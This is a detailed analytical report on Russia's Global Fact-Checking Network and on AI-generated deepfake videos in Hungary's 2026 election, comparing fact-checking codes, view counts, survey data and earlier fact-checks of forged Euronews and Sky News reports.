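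It is doubtful that the Russian network would meet the needs of a country with no certified fact-checker, though people there could use one and might reasonably want it to be independent of Washington and Brussels. Tabak said the network would unite fact-checkers "around those who share our views and values". Zakharova said it would help Russia counter "destructive Western actions using our own constructive agenda". Both statements describe an alliance of like-minded members, which has no obvious way to catch the mistakes they share.

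Criticism of the network has also come from outside Europe and the United States. Taiwan FactCheck Center, an IFCN member, describes it as a propaganda tool in disguise in *事實查核,真的假的?* (roughly, "Fact-checking: is it for real?").

The network has dismissed such criticism as politically motivated. One of its members, the Portuguese lawyer Alexandre Guerreiro, gave a better answer when he told Rosauro (2025) that anyone who accuses the network of propaganda should name the publications and say what in them is untrue.

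### What reviewers found in the articles

Several reviewers have done what Guerreiro asks. The clearest error they found is in an article on Romania's elections. Citing the EU's 2024 Eurobarometer survey, the article said that only 22% of Romanians supported aid to refugees, 14% backed the EU's actions on Ukraine and 13% favoured Ukraine's EU candidate status. DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared these figures with the survey and found that actual support was significantly higher. DW did not print the correct percentages, but the survey is public.

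Another article claimed that the Soros family was the "shadow organizer" of protests against President Trump across the United States on 5 April 2025. Two of the groups behind the protests had received grants from the Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded, and the article treated this as proof of control. DW noted that the grants supported the groups' general work, that both groups list dozens of other funders, and that a much broader coalition backed the protests.

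Vasiliev's first check for the site tried to disprove an assassination attempt on Vladimir Putin, supposedly reported by the British tabloid The Sun. Rosauro read The Sun's story about a burning limousine said to come from Putin's motorcade and found no claim that the fire was an attack. In another case, the network sided with Trump after he said that only 4% of Ukrainians supported Volodymyr Zelensky. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita had disputed Trump's claim using a poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, and the network objected that the institute had interviewed people by telephone. Telephone polls in wartime do have weaknesses, but the network cited no other survey, and those weaknesses are not evidence for Trump's figure.

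In May 2025 Christelle Néant, a French-born writer who took Russian citizenship in 2023, argued on the network's site that the occupying authorities' seizure of homes in Mariupol was "legal". Nilsson-Julien reported in *Russia launches fact-checking website which conceals pro-Kremlin narratives* that her article did not mention the Russian occupation or the forced displacement of residents. A line at the bottom said the material reflected the author's personal position, but Nilsson-Julien pointed out that the network's code forbids fact-checkers to express personal opinions in published material.

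Two reviews counted articles instead of picking examples:

| Reviewer | Items | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters Without Borders, June 2025 | 39 | At least 15 mainly promoted the network and its members |
| Rosauro for Lupa, to 22 August 2025 | 60 | 19 were fact-checks; 17 attacked the EU; the 60 items together contained at least 95 criticisms of news outlets, fact-checkers and platforms |

Neither review scored every article for accuracy, so the share of the network's factual claims that are wrong is unknown. The network has published serious errors, but the examples come from critics, who naturally chose bad articles. EUvsDisinfo, which is openly hostile to the network, conceded that the information "is often not necessarily wrong" and objected more to its emptiness and its avoidance of Russian topics.

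Most of the reviewers also have a stake in the matter. Lupa and Truthmeter, Anastasovska's outlet, belong to the IFCN, whose name differs from the network's by one word. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, gives TASS 15 points out of 100. Its editor McKenzie Sadeghi called the network "an effort to defend Russian disinformation" (Sadeghi (2025), in *The Truth About Russia’s New ‘Global Fact-Checking Network’*). NewsGuard had earlier reported that a Moscow-based network was feeding propaganda to Western chatbots. The Russian fact-checkers then attacked the Norwegian broadcaster NRK for covering this, without mentioning that NRK's report was based on NewsGuard's research.

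The network's critics also make mistakes. DW wrongly linked the American sanctions on ANO Dialog to Russia's presidential election instead of the American one. But the Romanian figures are false regardless of who pointed it out. Stephen Hutchings, a professor of Russian studies at the University of Manchester, is less of a professional rival to the network. He told Rosauro that much of its output rebuts Western accusations against the Kremlin rather than promoting a positive image of Russia, and he described it as part of a wider Russian strategy of copying Western methods and inverting them.

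### Two codes of conduct

On paper, the network's standards are better than some critics say. GFCN's *Code of responsible fact-checking* (2024) requires fact-checkers to give information about their methods and sources and to explain in accessible terms how they reached their conclusions. This contradicts Rosauro's claim, which Anastasovska repeated, that the network imposes no criteria for citing sources.

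The IFCN's code, reproduced in IFCN's *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers’ code of principles*, is for organisations that regularly publish non-partisan reports on the accuracy of public claims. A signatory's page, *International Fact Checking Network*, has the wording of the individual commitments. The two codes compare as follows:

| | IFCN | Global Fact-Checking Network |
|---|---|---|
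| Non-partisanship | The same standard for every claim; no concentration on one side; no policy positions on the issues checked | Objectivity and no personal opinions in published work; also "harmonization of national interests" |
| Sources | All sources, in enough detail for readers to repeat the work, unless this would endanger someone | Information about sources and access to the results |
| Funding | Disclosure of funding and organisation | No requirement |
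| Method | A published method | An open method, explained accessibly |
| Corrections | An open and honest corrections policy | Prompt correction of errors, if necessary with a check by the network's own bodies |
| Assessment | Outside assessors review each application | The network makes random checks and may publish the results |

The two codes have similar requirements on method, and their requirements on sources and corrections overlap. The Russian code is vaguer about non-partisanship. A fact-checker cannot easily harmonise national interests and also ignore them, and the code does not prohibit examining only one side or require anyone to disclose who pays them.

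The most important difference is in assessment, because a code is only a promise unless someone checks that members follow it. The IFCN's website says its assessors are journalists and media experts who know the applicant's country, and that an advisory board helps oversee the process. In 2024 it certified 116 of 226 applications, according to Poynter, although some of the others may still have been under review. The Russian network's founders also promised training and compliance checks for new members, but its own council decides whom to admit.

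### What Lakmusz had to show

EFCSN's *Lakmusz* (2023), the European network's published assessment of the Hungarian fact-checking site, gives a better idea of what outside review involves. The European code covers much the same subjects as the IFCN's. Two assessors, Bálint Fábok and Éva Vajda, went through the criteria one by one in the autumn of 2023. On about a dozen points, at least one of them asked for more information before accepting the application.

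To show that it was non-partisan, Lakmusz had to submit examples of its work. It sent checks of the leading questions in the government's "national consultations", mass questionnaires sent to voters, and a similar check of a consultation by the opposition politician Péter Márki-Zay. It also sent one article confirming some of Orbán's claims about vocational training and another finding a minister partly right about teachers' strikes in Germany. These examples are useful evidence because a partisan site would have little reason to publish them.

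Lakmusz also reports whom it has checked. In its first year it published 262 articles, 161 of them checks of specific claims. Politicians were the source in 72 cases, of which 46 concerned the government side, 24 the opposition and two both. A critic could object to the ratio of nearly two government claims for every opposition claim. The count cannot show whether the selection was fair, because a governing party usually makes more of the statements that matter and the count does not include how many false claims each side made.

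The site also listed improvements, including a new code of ethics, more published financial detail and a revised corrections policy. It told the assessors that it had not needed to issue a correction since its launch. This is surprising for 262 articles. It could reflect careful work or a narrow definition of a correction, since Lakmusz keeps a separate list of amended articles.

The public cannot repeat the check of an applicant's registration, ownership and finances, because those documents go only to the assessors and the EFCSN's governance body. According to EFCSN, the fact-checking organisations already in the network elect that body's 11 members, who make the final decision. Fact-checkers therefore largely judge their own profession, though applicants do not decide on their own applications.

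### European money and Russian money

The counter-charge is that European fact-checkers also depend on political funding. Lakmusz and HDMO do have a conflict of interest, because they rely on Commission grants. The important questions are how much readers know about the funding, whether the funder can control the content, and whether anyone outside checks the work.

The simplest way to compare the Global Fact-Checking Network with HDMO and the IFCN is by what is public about their finances. Enough is public about the Commission's grants that a hostile newspaper has reported HDMO's budget. The IFCN has published its income and expenses from 2019 onwards, according to its *International Fact-Checking Network Transparency Statement*. The Global Fact-Checking Network has released no figures, so nobody can write a comparable article about it.

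Editorial control is harder to observe from outside. Lakmusz's principles reserve all decisions on content for its editorial staff, and its assessors accepted this. But a grant can still influence editors without any instruction if they worry about its renewal. One test is whether a fact-checker ever contradicts its funder. None of the articles that Lakmusz submitted as proof of impartiality examines a claim by the Commission, which weakens its evidence. However, Lakmusz has criticised Tisza, the party that Brussels was widely thought to prefer.

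The Russian network hardly separates the two roles. Tabak heads both the network and two of the organisations behind it, and an ANO Dialog official writes some of its checks. Rosauro found that the joining rules also require members to obey Russian law wherever they live. Since March 2022, spreading what Russian courts consider false information about the armed forces has carried a sentence of up to 15 years in prison. A member who confirmed that Russian troops had killed civilians in Bucha would therefore risk breaking both the law and the network's rules.

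Angie Drobnic Holan, the director of the IFCN, told DW that journalists "must be free to publish findings that contradict the government" and that she doubted the network allowed this. Tabak later told the Nizhny Novgorod forum that the head of the IFCN had said Russia could not create fact-checking projects, and he called this the best acknowledgement of the network's work. Holan's statement to DW was narrower, since it concerned the freedom to contradict a government rather than anyone's nationality.

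### Why an interested source can still be right

None of this makes a particular statement by the network false, because a claim's truth depends on the facts it describes, whoever makes it. For example, the counterfeit Euronews site has the same registration date whether TASS, Lead Stories or the forger reports it. A reader who can look up the registration doesn't need to trust whoever reported the date.

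If an analyst says that a video's narration is entirely AI-generated but gives no detector result or method, readers cannot check the claim and have to rely on the analyst's record. Even a good record is no substitute for evidence, and the network's record includes misquoted survey figures. Its unsupported statements therefore deserve less confidence than those from an organisation with outside review.

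A fact-checker's selection of cases can also mislead readers, even if everything it says about them is true. Suppose a campaign contains 100 deceptive videos, 90 from one party and 10 from another, and a fact-checker describes two from each. All four descriptions may be accurate, but readers will think the parties behaved alike. Someone would have to look for the other 96 videos to find the error, because rechecking the four would not reveal it.

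If a fact-checker regularly criticises every party and reports nothing about one of them, there may have been little to report. Its silence is much weaker evidence of that if it had an interest in not reporting what it found. The network's April analysis named no AI video from Fidesz, but this is poor evidence that Fidesz made few. Lakmusz's silence about a Tisza video would be somewhat better evidence, though Lakmusz's dependence on the Commission weakens it. A claim about which side made most of the AI content therefore needs a count with a stated method that other researchers can repeat.

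## Who made most of the AI content, and whether it misled voters

Both camps used AI in Hungary's campaign, but the researchers who followed it most closely agree that Fidesz and its allies used it far more, although nobody has published a complete count. Two days before the vote, Demény and colleagues wrote that Fidesz and its proxy organisations were the most intensive users of AI videos, and that the Democratic Coalition appeared to be the only significant user on the opposition side. Lakmusz's fact-checkers reached nearly the same conclusion, and the OSCE's observers took both of their examples from the governing side.

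These three findings are not independent, because Political Capital and Lakmusz both belong to the EU-funded HDMO, and the observers relied on Lakmusz for some of their information about Facebook. But most of the evidence is public Facebook posts, so readers can look up the videos and their view counts.

### Political Capital's catalogue of videos

The study covers AI videos that carried the campaign's main messages and either reached many users or provoked intense public debate. It records who posted each video, its Facebook views, and any ads promoting it that turned up in a search of Meta's Ad Library. It sets no minimum number of views and does not give the number of other videos examined, so it is a catalogue of prominent cases rather than a representative sample.

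In the 33-second video that caused the most outrage, a young girl waits for her father to return from a war, but his captors execute him. Fidesz's Budapest branch posted it on 18 February 2026, and the national party followed a day later. Its message was that Magyar could not say no to Brussels and would send Hungarian soldiers to die in Ukraine.

The AI video of von der Leyen phoning Magyar is dark and cinematic and was not made to look real. It appeared on 4 February on Orbán's page, which rarely carried AI content, and soon afterwards on NEM's. NEM promoted it with 15 versions of an advertisement, several of which reached more than 400,000 users each.

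The pension video that Balázs Orbán posted in October was more deceptive. It showed Magyar making statements about pension cuts that other people associated with Tisza had made. Magyar announced a criminal complaint. Hungary has no special law on AI in politics, but making a false recording that could damage someone's reputation is a crime there.

NEM's own videos had the largest audiences. Some supported Fidesz's claim that Ukrainians had developed Tisza's mobile app and were receiving its users' data. In another, Magyar mutters in a straitjacket in a psychiatric cell. The study gives view counts for 15 pro-government videos:

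| Video | Posted by | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon about Tisza's alleged policies | NEM | 10 October 2025 | 28 million |
| "Tisza Santa Claus" brings harmful gifts | NEM | Before Christmas 2025 | 17 million |
| Magyar and Ruszin-Szendi seize a young man for the army | NEM | 31 October 2025 | 10 million |
| Zelensky watches the users of Tisza's app | NEM | November 2025 | 10 million |
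| Von der Leyen tells Magyar where to drive | Hungarian government's page, with ads by NEM | 28 November 2025 | 9.2 million |
| Magyar in a straitjacket | NEM | 17 October 2025 | 7.4 million |
| Von der Leyen telephones Magyar | NEM; Viktor Orbán | February 2026 | 3.7 million; 1.8 million |
| Soldier's execution | Fidesz; Fidesz Budapest | February 2026 | 818,000; 700,000 |
| Zelensky presents Tisza's app | Viktor Orbán | 11 October 2025 | 1.2 million |
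| Magyar on pension cuts | Balázs Orbán | 28 October 2025 | 500,000 |
| Magyar smashes a cardboard figure of Orbán | Fidesz parliamentary group | 13 October 2025 | 239,000 |
| Four videos about the horrors of war | Two pages of unknown ownership | No date | 182,000 to 210,000 each |

Demény and colleagues also claim that no other EU country had seen government actors use deepfakes on such a scale. That may be true, but they support it with selected examples from other elections, not counts from other countries.

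### Other AI content on both sides

EDMO's brief on Lakmusz's work calls AI "omnipresent" in the communication of the governing party and its allies. Lakmusz had not seen opposition parties push AI content "in similar volumes".

The brief adds two pro-government cases to Political Capital's list. The Fidesz politician Balázs Hidvéghi made a video in which István Kapitány, a leading Tisza politician, says a sentence he never said. Pro-government media had already distorted a real quotation from Kapitány to the same effect. The video had an inconspicuous AI label. In March the pro-government outlet Ripost created an AI photo after the Hungarian authorities stopped a Ukrainian van carrying money and gold. The picture exaggerated the amount of money and made the arrested Ukrainian bank officers look like mafiosi.

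Fidesz is closely connected to NEM, although it might object that it is not responsible for what NEM publishes. Gábor Szűcs, one of NEM's founders, was a candidate on Fidesz's party list, and the prime minister and NEM both posted the telephone video.

Tisza used AI too. Magyar and several colleagues posted AI-generated TIME magazine covers that showed them as Person of the Year. According to Desmarais, Political Capital thought the images promoted the "myth of the man who defies power" and also found that Tisza politicians used AI to respond to attempts to discredit them. The covers imitated a real news brand, the technique that the GFCN condemned. They were not very deceptive, because several politicians from one party were very unlikely to have all won the same title.

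Some AI content may have reached voters on paper. In *Hungary's 2026 Election*, Krekó, Demény and colleagues say that AI wrote the forged Tisza programme. Szelényi is less certain, citing only "credible indications". Krekó, Demény and colleagues also say that a tabloid about the programme's supposed promises, such as extra taxes on pets, went to every household despite the court ruling against the claims. If they are right that AI wrote the programme, its claims may have reached more people through the tabloid than any of the videos did.

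### The estimate that 90% was domestic

Szilárd Teczár, a journalist at Lakmusz, estimated that at least 90% of the campaign's disinformation came from inside Hungary. Teczár told Desmarais that the figure could be higher if measured by reach and impact. Fidesz was the dominant domestic source, along with media under its influence, NEM, and the pro-government influencer network Megafon.

This is an informed estimate, but Teczár cited no count to support it. It covers all disinformation, including misleadingly edited videos and false statements that involved no AI. It also compares domestic with foreign sources, so it does not mean that Fidesz made 90% of the AI content.

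Other fact-checkers in the region have had similar experiences. The Reuters Institute's *What fact-checkers in Central and Eastern Europe learnt* draws on newsrooms in five countries, including Hungary, and concludes that domestic actors often produce the most viral and damaging disinformation. False stories about Hungary also circulated in other European countries. Before the vote, these stories mostly supported Fidesz, according to EDMO (2026). One claimed that Hungary had joined the BRICS group of emerging economies.

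### What the election observers said about AI

OSCE observers monitored 99 political actors on Facebook and Instagram. In its preliminary statement, ODIHR expressed concern that generative AI and manipulated content were being used for "domestic disinformation" and to discredit rivals.

The statement refers neutrally to videos "by political actors" and gives no figures for individual parties. However, the themes it mentions are Tisza's alleged plans to raise taxes and bring back conscription, and its two examples are the execution video and the telephone call. It also says that someone complained to the EU authorities about the execution video on 23 February, calling it "emotional terror".

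Many of the observers' sources were worried about both domestic AI content and foreign interference, according to ODIHR's *Interim Report* (2026), which covers the month to 25 March. By election day, ODIHR found them more concerned about domestic manipulation through government statements, media coverage and online campaigning than about foreign interference.

### Comparing the audiences

According to Political Capital's figures, the 15 pro-government videos had about 91 million views. The six videos from Ellenszél, on the other side, had between 141,000 and 330,000 views each, or between 1.0 and 1.8 million in total. By this rough comparison, the pro-government videos had at least 50 times as many views.

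That ratio exaggerates the difference in the number of people reached, because one person can account for many views. Just over four million people in Hungary visited Facebook in February 2026, according to ODIHR's interim report, so NEM's cartoon had about seven views for each of them. The Santa Claus video had 17 million views but reached at least 1.9 million different users, according to the Ad Library. That video alone probably reached more people than Ellenszél's whole series, which had at most 1.8 million viewers, and fewer if anyone watched more than one of the videos.

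Advertising explains most of the gap in views. The videos that NEM posted or advertised account for about 85 million of the 91 million views, and Meta's ban should have prevented those ads. The other pro-government uploads had about 6 million views, roughly three to six times as many as Ellenszél's. This ratio is a better guide to how much interest each side's videos attracted than the ratio of total views, which better reflects how often the videos appeared on people's screens.

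The view counts for the execution video and Ellenszél's series are from 10 March, and the study gives no dates for the others. The timing probably matters little, because views tend to level off quickly. A later study by Political Capital gives 842,000 and 714,000 views for the two copies of the execution video, less than 3% more than in March.

The selection of videos could be a bigger problem, because choosing videos for their reach favours the side with an advertising budget, and the authors may have missed many small opposition videos. But closing the gap in total views would take about 300 more videos as popular as Ellenszél's, and neither Political Capital nor Lakmusz reported anything on that scale.

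The comparison changes if only realistic videos are counted. The study calls Ellenszél's series "highly realistic", whereas much of NEM's output was cartoonish or plainly fictional. Three of the listed pro-government videos could pass for real footage: the pension video, the cardboard-figure video (which altered real footage of Magyar's tour) and the execution scene (which the study calls "fully realistic"). Together they had about 2.3 million views, not far above Ellenszél's total. Lakmusz considered the execution video clearly recognisable as AI, and without it the three videos' total falls to about 740,000, below Ellenszél's.

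These smaller totals leave out Hidvéghi's video of Kapitány, for which neither source gives a view count, and may leave out other realistic fakes. There is therefore strong evidence that Fidesz and its allies dominated AI content overall, but much weaker evidence about which side's realistic fakes had the larger audience.

### Whether manipulation came "from across the political spectrum"

The GFCN's conclusion is literally true. Fidesz posted deepfakes, Ellenszél invented Hungarian voters, and Tisza misused price statistics. The conclusion would hold even if Fidesz did more, because the network made no claim about how much each did.

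TASS's choice of examples is misleading. Ellenszél, the only producer it names, accounts for 1–2% of the views in Political Capital's catalogue. A reader who knew the campaign only from TASS's article would reasonably conclude that the opposition was the main domestic user of AI.

Examples from Fidesz's side were easy to find. Political Capital published its study six days before the article appeared, Magyar had announced his criminal complaint in October, and several of the videos were on the official pages of Orbán and his party.

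The network's complaint that Ellenszél did not label its AI content has more merit. ODIHR says the execution video and Orbán's post of the telephone call both carried a notice that they were AI-generated, but EDMO's brief describes the same content as "not labelled". The notice may have been in the text of a post rather than on the video itself, or NEM's copy may have lacked it. If ODIHR is right, Fidesz was more open about AI in these two posts than Ellenszél was in its series.

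Hungarian law did not require labels on AI content. The EU's AI Act does require them on deepfakes, but according to Demény and colleagues, that requirement would take effect on 2 August 2026. Meta had promised to label AI content when it detected it or when users disclosed it, yet investigations suggested that most AI content had no label.

### How many people the videos fooled

The main evidence on voters' reactions is a survey that the polling company Medián carried out for Political Capital. It interviewed a representative sample of 1,000 adults by telephone from 23 to 26 March 2026. The percentages do not all refer to the same group:

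| Answer | Share | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen political videos on social media that they believed to be AI-generated or manipulated | 73% | All respondents |
| Saw such videos at least "fairly often" | 71% | Those who had seen them |
| Had been unsure whether a video was authentic | 52% | Those who had seen them |
| Had believed a video was authentic and later learned that it was not | 37% | Either all respondents or those who had seen such videos |
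| Considered such videos in politics entirely unacceptable | 90% | All respondents |

Political Capital's two studies differ on which group the 37% refers to. The main text of the April study says "respondents", but the later study refers to people who had encountered the videos. If the first is right, 37% of all adults had at some point taken an AI video for a real one; if the second is right, 27% had. The later study also applies the 73% to social media users, although the original figure covers everyone in the sample.

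Either way, many people had been fooled at least once, and the true number may be higher because respondents could report only mistakes they had discovered. But the published questions did not cover who made the videos or what they showed. Some of those fooled may have been watching Ellenszél's series, or a trivial clip with no bearing on their vote. The 52% who had been unsure may include people who doubted a genuine recording.

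In the survey, 88% of Tisza supporters said they had seen AI videos, compared with 53% of Fidesz supporters. Fidesz supporters may have seen fewer of them, or they may have seen just as many and recognised fewer, in which case the survey undercounts the people most likely to have believed the videos. Fidesz supporters were also less confident in their ability to detect AI videos, rating it 3.2 on average on a five-point scale, while Tisza supporters rated theirs above 4.

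However, confidence is a poor measure of skill. Of all respondents, 63% said they could recognise AI videos, but only 14% thought the average user was likely to. Both answers could be right only if most respondents were much better at it than the average user. Medián did not test whether respondents could tell real clips from fake ones.

### Whether a recognisable fake can still persuade

Lakmusz and Political Capital disagree about how much harm the videos could do. Lakmusz saw little risk that obvious fiction would deceive viewers, but Political Capital emphasised that a vivid scene can frighten or anger people and shape their judgements even when they know it is artificial.

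Both can be right, because they describe different effects. A viewer may know that the soldier's execution never happened and still come away more afraid of war. Demény and colleagues cite experiments in which false information continued to influence people after a correction, including recent work by Clark and Lewandowsky on deepfakes that carried warnings. This makes an emotional effect plausible in Hungary, but the experiments did not test the Hungarian videos. The videos could also have frightened viewers without changing how they voted.

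Political Capital's assessment changed after the election. In April, Demény and colleagues wrote that the survey had confirmed a "massive" impact. After the vote, Krekó and colleagues judged AI manipulation "only partially successful" in swaying opinion, and the institute concluded in a later study that the videos were unlikely to have had their intended effect. All three texts rely on the same survey, which measured exposure, confusion and disapproval but not persuasion, so it cannot show whether the effect was large or small.

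Other polls come closer to measuring whether the videos misled voters. Policy Solutions, a Hungarian research institute, found that 46% of Hungarians saw an immediate threat of war in 2025, but 29% did in 2026. So the fear that the videos were meant to spread declined while the videos were circulating. In Political Capital's survey, 62% of the public rejected Fidesz's claim that Ukraine and the West wanted to pull Hungary into the war, although 78% of government supporters accepted it.

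These results make it unlikely that the campaign won over many new believers. They are consistent with the campaign reinforcing the beliefs of existing Fidesz supporters, but do not prove that it did. People who accepted the claim for other reasons may have chosen Fidesz because of that belief, and fear of war might have fallen further without the videos.

### Why the campaign failed

Krekó and colleagues first explain the result by saying that the public rejected the method, since 90% found AI manipulation in politics unacceptable. This explanation is weak by itself, because people often disapprove of a technique that works on them and may not notice it when they see it. In a later study, Political Capital argues that the message had reached saturation. After years of warnings about enemies, the threats had to become ever more extreme, and by 2026 more views no longer brought more supporters.

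The same study gives several political reasons:

- Magyar was a credible alternative. By June 2025, 53% of Hungarians thought he would be a competent prime minister, compared with 44% for Orbán.
- Tisza talked about living standards, health care and corruption, which mattered more to many voters than the war.
- Magyar and investigative journalists warned of smear campaigns and Russian interference in advance. Research on "prebunking" has found that such warnings make people more resistant to manipulation.
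- Reports of close contacts between Hungarian and Russian officials damaged Fidesz's claim to defend national sovereignty.

The end of paid political advertising also hurt Fidesz. In the first nine months of 2025, actors linked to the party had spent €9.2 million on political ads on Google and Meta, 87% of the Hungarian total. NEM's evasion of the ban replaced only part of the reach Fidesz lost. Fidesz was at a disadvantage in unpaid posts. From 13 January to 13 March, Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts drew 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's.

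An interviewee in Global Voices' *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (2026) emphasised timing. Earlier Fidesz campaigns had offered a solution to a current worry, such as utility prices, refugees or a war next door, but in 2026 the party had no new worry to campaign on.

All these explanations are plausible, but they came after the result, and none isolates the effect of the AI videos. Tisza had led the polls for months, so Fidesz might have lost by a similar margin without the videos. The videos might instead have saved it from a heavier defeat. In Tech Policy Press' *Orbán’s Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation Is Not a Political Magic Trick*, fact-checkers warn against inferring that disinformation works when the politician who uses it most wins, or that it fails when that politician loses.

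In its April study, Political Capital calls the impact of a fake recording "visible" in the results of Slovakia's 2023 election. The recording appeared two days before the vote, and in it the leader of Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss buying votes. Robert Fico's party, Smer, had led by 0.5 to 1.5 points in the last polls and won by almost five, but polling errors or late decisions could also explain the difference. In Ireland, a deepfake three days before the 2025 presidential vote showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing. Her support in the polls fell from 44% to 40%, yet she won with 63% of first preferences.

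A local comparison would be a better test than the national result. The two pages of unknown ownership in Political Capital's catalogue aimed 473 ads at a single constituency, Pest County 5, where Justice Minister Bence Tuzson was the Fidesz candidate. Their four most-watched videos had about ten plays for each of the constituency's 76,000 voters. Researchers could compare the change in Fidesz's vote there with the change in similar constituencies nearby, though they would have to allow for other deceptive ads there. Lakmusz found that the Fidesz candidates who had been most active in spreading disinformation or getting round the campaign rules did not do very well. Since Fidesz lost ground across the country, that finding would mean more if these candidates had done worse than other Fidesz candidates in comparable seats.

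## How the network's examples compare with earlier fact-checks

Other fact-checkers had covered all three of the network's examples before TASS reported the network's analysis on 16 April. Their work supports most of what the network wrote about the individual fakes and shows no clear factual error in it. The network added a few details that Lead Stories, Euronews and Political Capital had not reported, but left out evidence that would have strengthened its case.

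### The false Euronews report

Two fact-checks of the "senile grandpa" story appeared on 24 March. Malashenko began with an English-language post on X by an account called SprinterPress. In the attached video, a narrator claims that Magyar said at a campaign event in the town of Nagykanizsa that Trump "keeps forgetting where he is". The narrator adds that Hungary would leave its agreements with the United States and strike better deals with EU partners, particularly Germany and France.

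In *Impersonating Euronews*, two of the broadcaster's journalists, Paternoster and Batista Cabanas, covered the article on the counterfeit website as well as the video. They found copies of the clip circulating from the evening of Monday 23 March, some with thousands of views. The accounts, mostly anonymous, posted similar captions in quick succession, which suggested coordination.

| Detail | Global Fact-Checking Network, 16 April | Earlier checks, 24 March |
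|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Real footage of Magyar's speech of 22 March | The same speech, mixed with generic footage related to the United States (Malashenko) |
| Sound | A woman's voice in place of the original soundtrack | A female narrator; two AI detectors gave 99% and 91.4% (Malashenko) |
| Counterfeit website | Registered on 20 March | Four days old on 24 March (Malashenko) |
| The word "grandpa" | Only at the 50-minute mark, about social policy | No "senile grandpa" in a machine-translated transcript (Malashenko) |
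| Euronews's response | None in TASS's article | A denial of any connection with the article or the website (Euronews) |
| Spread on X | No details in TASS's article | Mostly anonymous accounts posting in quick succession (Euronews) |

The two accounts of the website agree, since four days before 24 March is Friday 20 March. The forgers registered the site that day, Magyar spoke in Nagykanizsa on the Sunday, and the finished video was on X by Monday evening. They needed little more than a day to turn the rally recording into a fake news report because they only had to put a narrator over pictures of Magyar speaking, not imitate his voice or lip movements.

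The network's main addition is the word "nagyapai", which TASS translates as "grandpa". The timing it gives is possible, because Magyar was on stage from 4:00 to 1:13:35 in the recording, but the network is the only source for this detail. Anyone who understands Hungarian could check it in a few minutes, since Magyar posted the recording on his own YouTube account.

TASS's translation is slightly misleading. The Hungarian for "grandfather" is "nagyapa", while "nagyapai" is an adjective meaning "grandfatherly" or "of a grandfather". The adjective would be more natural in a passage about family policy than as an insult, so the grammar is consistent with the network's explanation.

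If the analysts searched the speech for Hungarian words, they avoided the weakness of Malashenko's machine translation. Their search could still have missed an insult, because Magyar could have insulted Trump without mentioning grandfathers. The most reliable check would be to read every passage where Magyar mentioned Trump, and neither Malashenko nor the network reports doing this.

TASS's article leaves out the broadcaster's denial and the link to the Russian operation Storm-1516, which Euronews repeated two days before the vote.

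The earlier checks also give reason to question whether the video was aimed at Hungarians. TASS presents it as an example of the manipulation of Hungarian voters, but SprinterPress captioned the video in English, and X's location tool placed the accounts that spread it in the United States and Africa. That tool can be wrong, for instance if a user hides their location with a VPN. Still, an English-language video about an insult to Trump looks better suited to annoying Americans than to persuading Hungarians. It could have reached Hungarian voters through translations or news coverage, but neither the network nor the two earlier checks show that it did.

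### The false Sky News report

Less material exists on the second forgery, but it is consistent with the network's account. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Sky News Report*, examined a post on X from 7 April by an account called MomsPostingLs. Its caption claimed that Magyar had left the race only hours after he criticised Vice President Vance's visit to Hungary as "election meddling", and ended by predicting that Orbán would win. The forgers or the account attached an invented withdrawal to a real event in the news that day.

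Payne searched Google News and Yahoo News and found no such story from Sky News or anyone else. The empty search is stronger evidence here than in the Euronews case, because every major outlet would have reported the withdrawal of the candidate leading the polls five days before the vote, while only one newsroom might report a rude remark in a long speech. For the same reason, the lack of a statement from Sky News hardly weakens Payne's check.

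Both accounts describe a false narration over real footage, but they differ slightly in how they describe the footage. The network calls it "stock news footage", which would normally mean generic library material, while Payne calls it real news footage. Neither identifies where the footage came from, so there is no way to tell which description is better.

The second and more important difference is that the network described the voiceover as "entirely AI-generated", while Payne wrote only that the narration was fake. The 99.9% score from the detection tool Hive Moderation applied to the video as a whole. If the pictures were genuine, the soundtrack is the most likely reason for the high score, but Payne did not report testing the soundtrack separately.

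The narration in both forgeries was probably synthetic. In the passages that TASS quotes, the network called only the Sky News narration synthetic, although the published evidence for that one is weaker.

The invented withdrawal resembles the deepfake of Catherine Connolly in Ireland. A candidate can quickly disprove such a story by appearing in public, but shortly before a vote its makers may want only a few hours of confusion.

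### Ellenszél's invented voters

The videos by Ellenszél, the outlet linked to the Democratic Coalition, have the longest history of the network's examples. Political Capital spotted them in February, and Lakmusz reported the finding in *Fearmongering with AI-generated videos, manipulated speeches and Péter Magyar’s Trump moment*, its digest for the week after 14 February. The digest described AI-generated videos of people saying they would vote for Orbán and Fidesz.

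Demény and colleagues gave the fullest account of the series in April. Ellenszél's Facebook page published six videos between 4 and 7 February. In each, someone asks Hungarians living abroad whether they will vote in the election, and they say they will, for Orbán or Fidesz. Every exchange ends in mocking laughter. Demény and colleagues thought the videos could make opposition voters in Hungary resent Hungarians abroad. The network similarly described the series as meant to discredit Hungarians abroad.

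The series may have continued after those four days. EDMO's brief refers to a campaign in "February-March" and links to a Lakmusz article of 3 March. The article's headline calls the AI videos helping the Democratic Coalition extremely lifelike, and mentions fake Hungarians from abroad and an AI version of someone called Matolcsy, presumably György Matolcsy, the former governor of Hungary's central bank. If that video showed him saying things he had never said, it would have been a better example of the deepfakes the network warned about than the clip it described, which shows no identifiable person.

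The network's new example is the clip about money for church renovations. Neither Demény and colleagues nor Lakmusz's weekly digests mention churches. The clip fits the rest of the series, and its inclusion suggests that the analysts watched at least one video themselves or had another source.

The signs of AI that the network listed fit less well with the earlier descriptions. It reported unnaturally symmetrical faces and plastic-looking expressions, whereas Demény and colleagues called the videos "highly realistic". The two descriptions may apply to different clips, or the analysts may have looked more closely than an ordinary viewer would. But if the videos were lifelike, visible flaws were a poor way to identify them. The network did not measure the symmetry of the faces or compare them with those of real people, so its judgement depends on how the faces looked to its analysts.

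The missing natural background is also ambiguous, because many phones blur whatever is behind a speaker. The 15-second length would be more informative if the analysts had shown that it recurred, but TASS gives the length of only one clip. When Lakmusz investigated a network of roughly 80 Facebook and TikTok pages that spread government messages, it treated similar video length as one sign of a common source. If all six Ellenszél videos last exactly 15 seconds, they probably share a production method, though that would not show that the method was AI.

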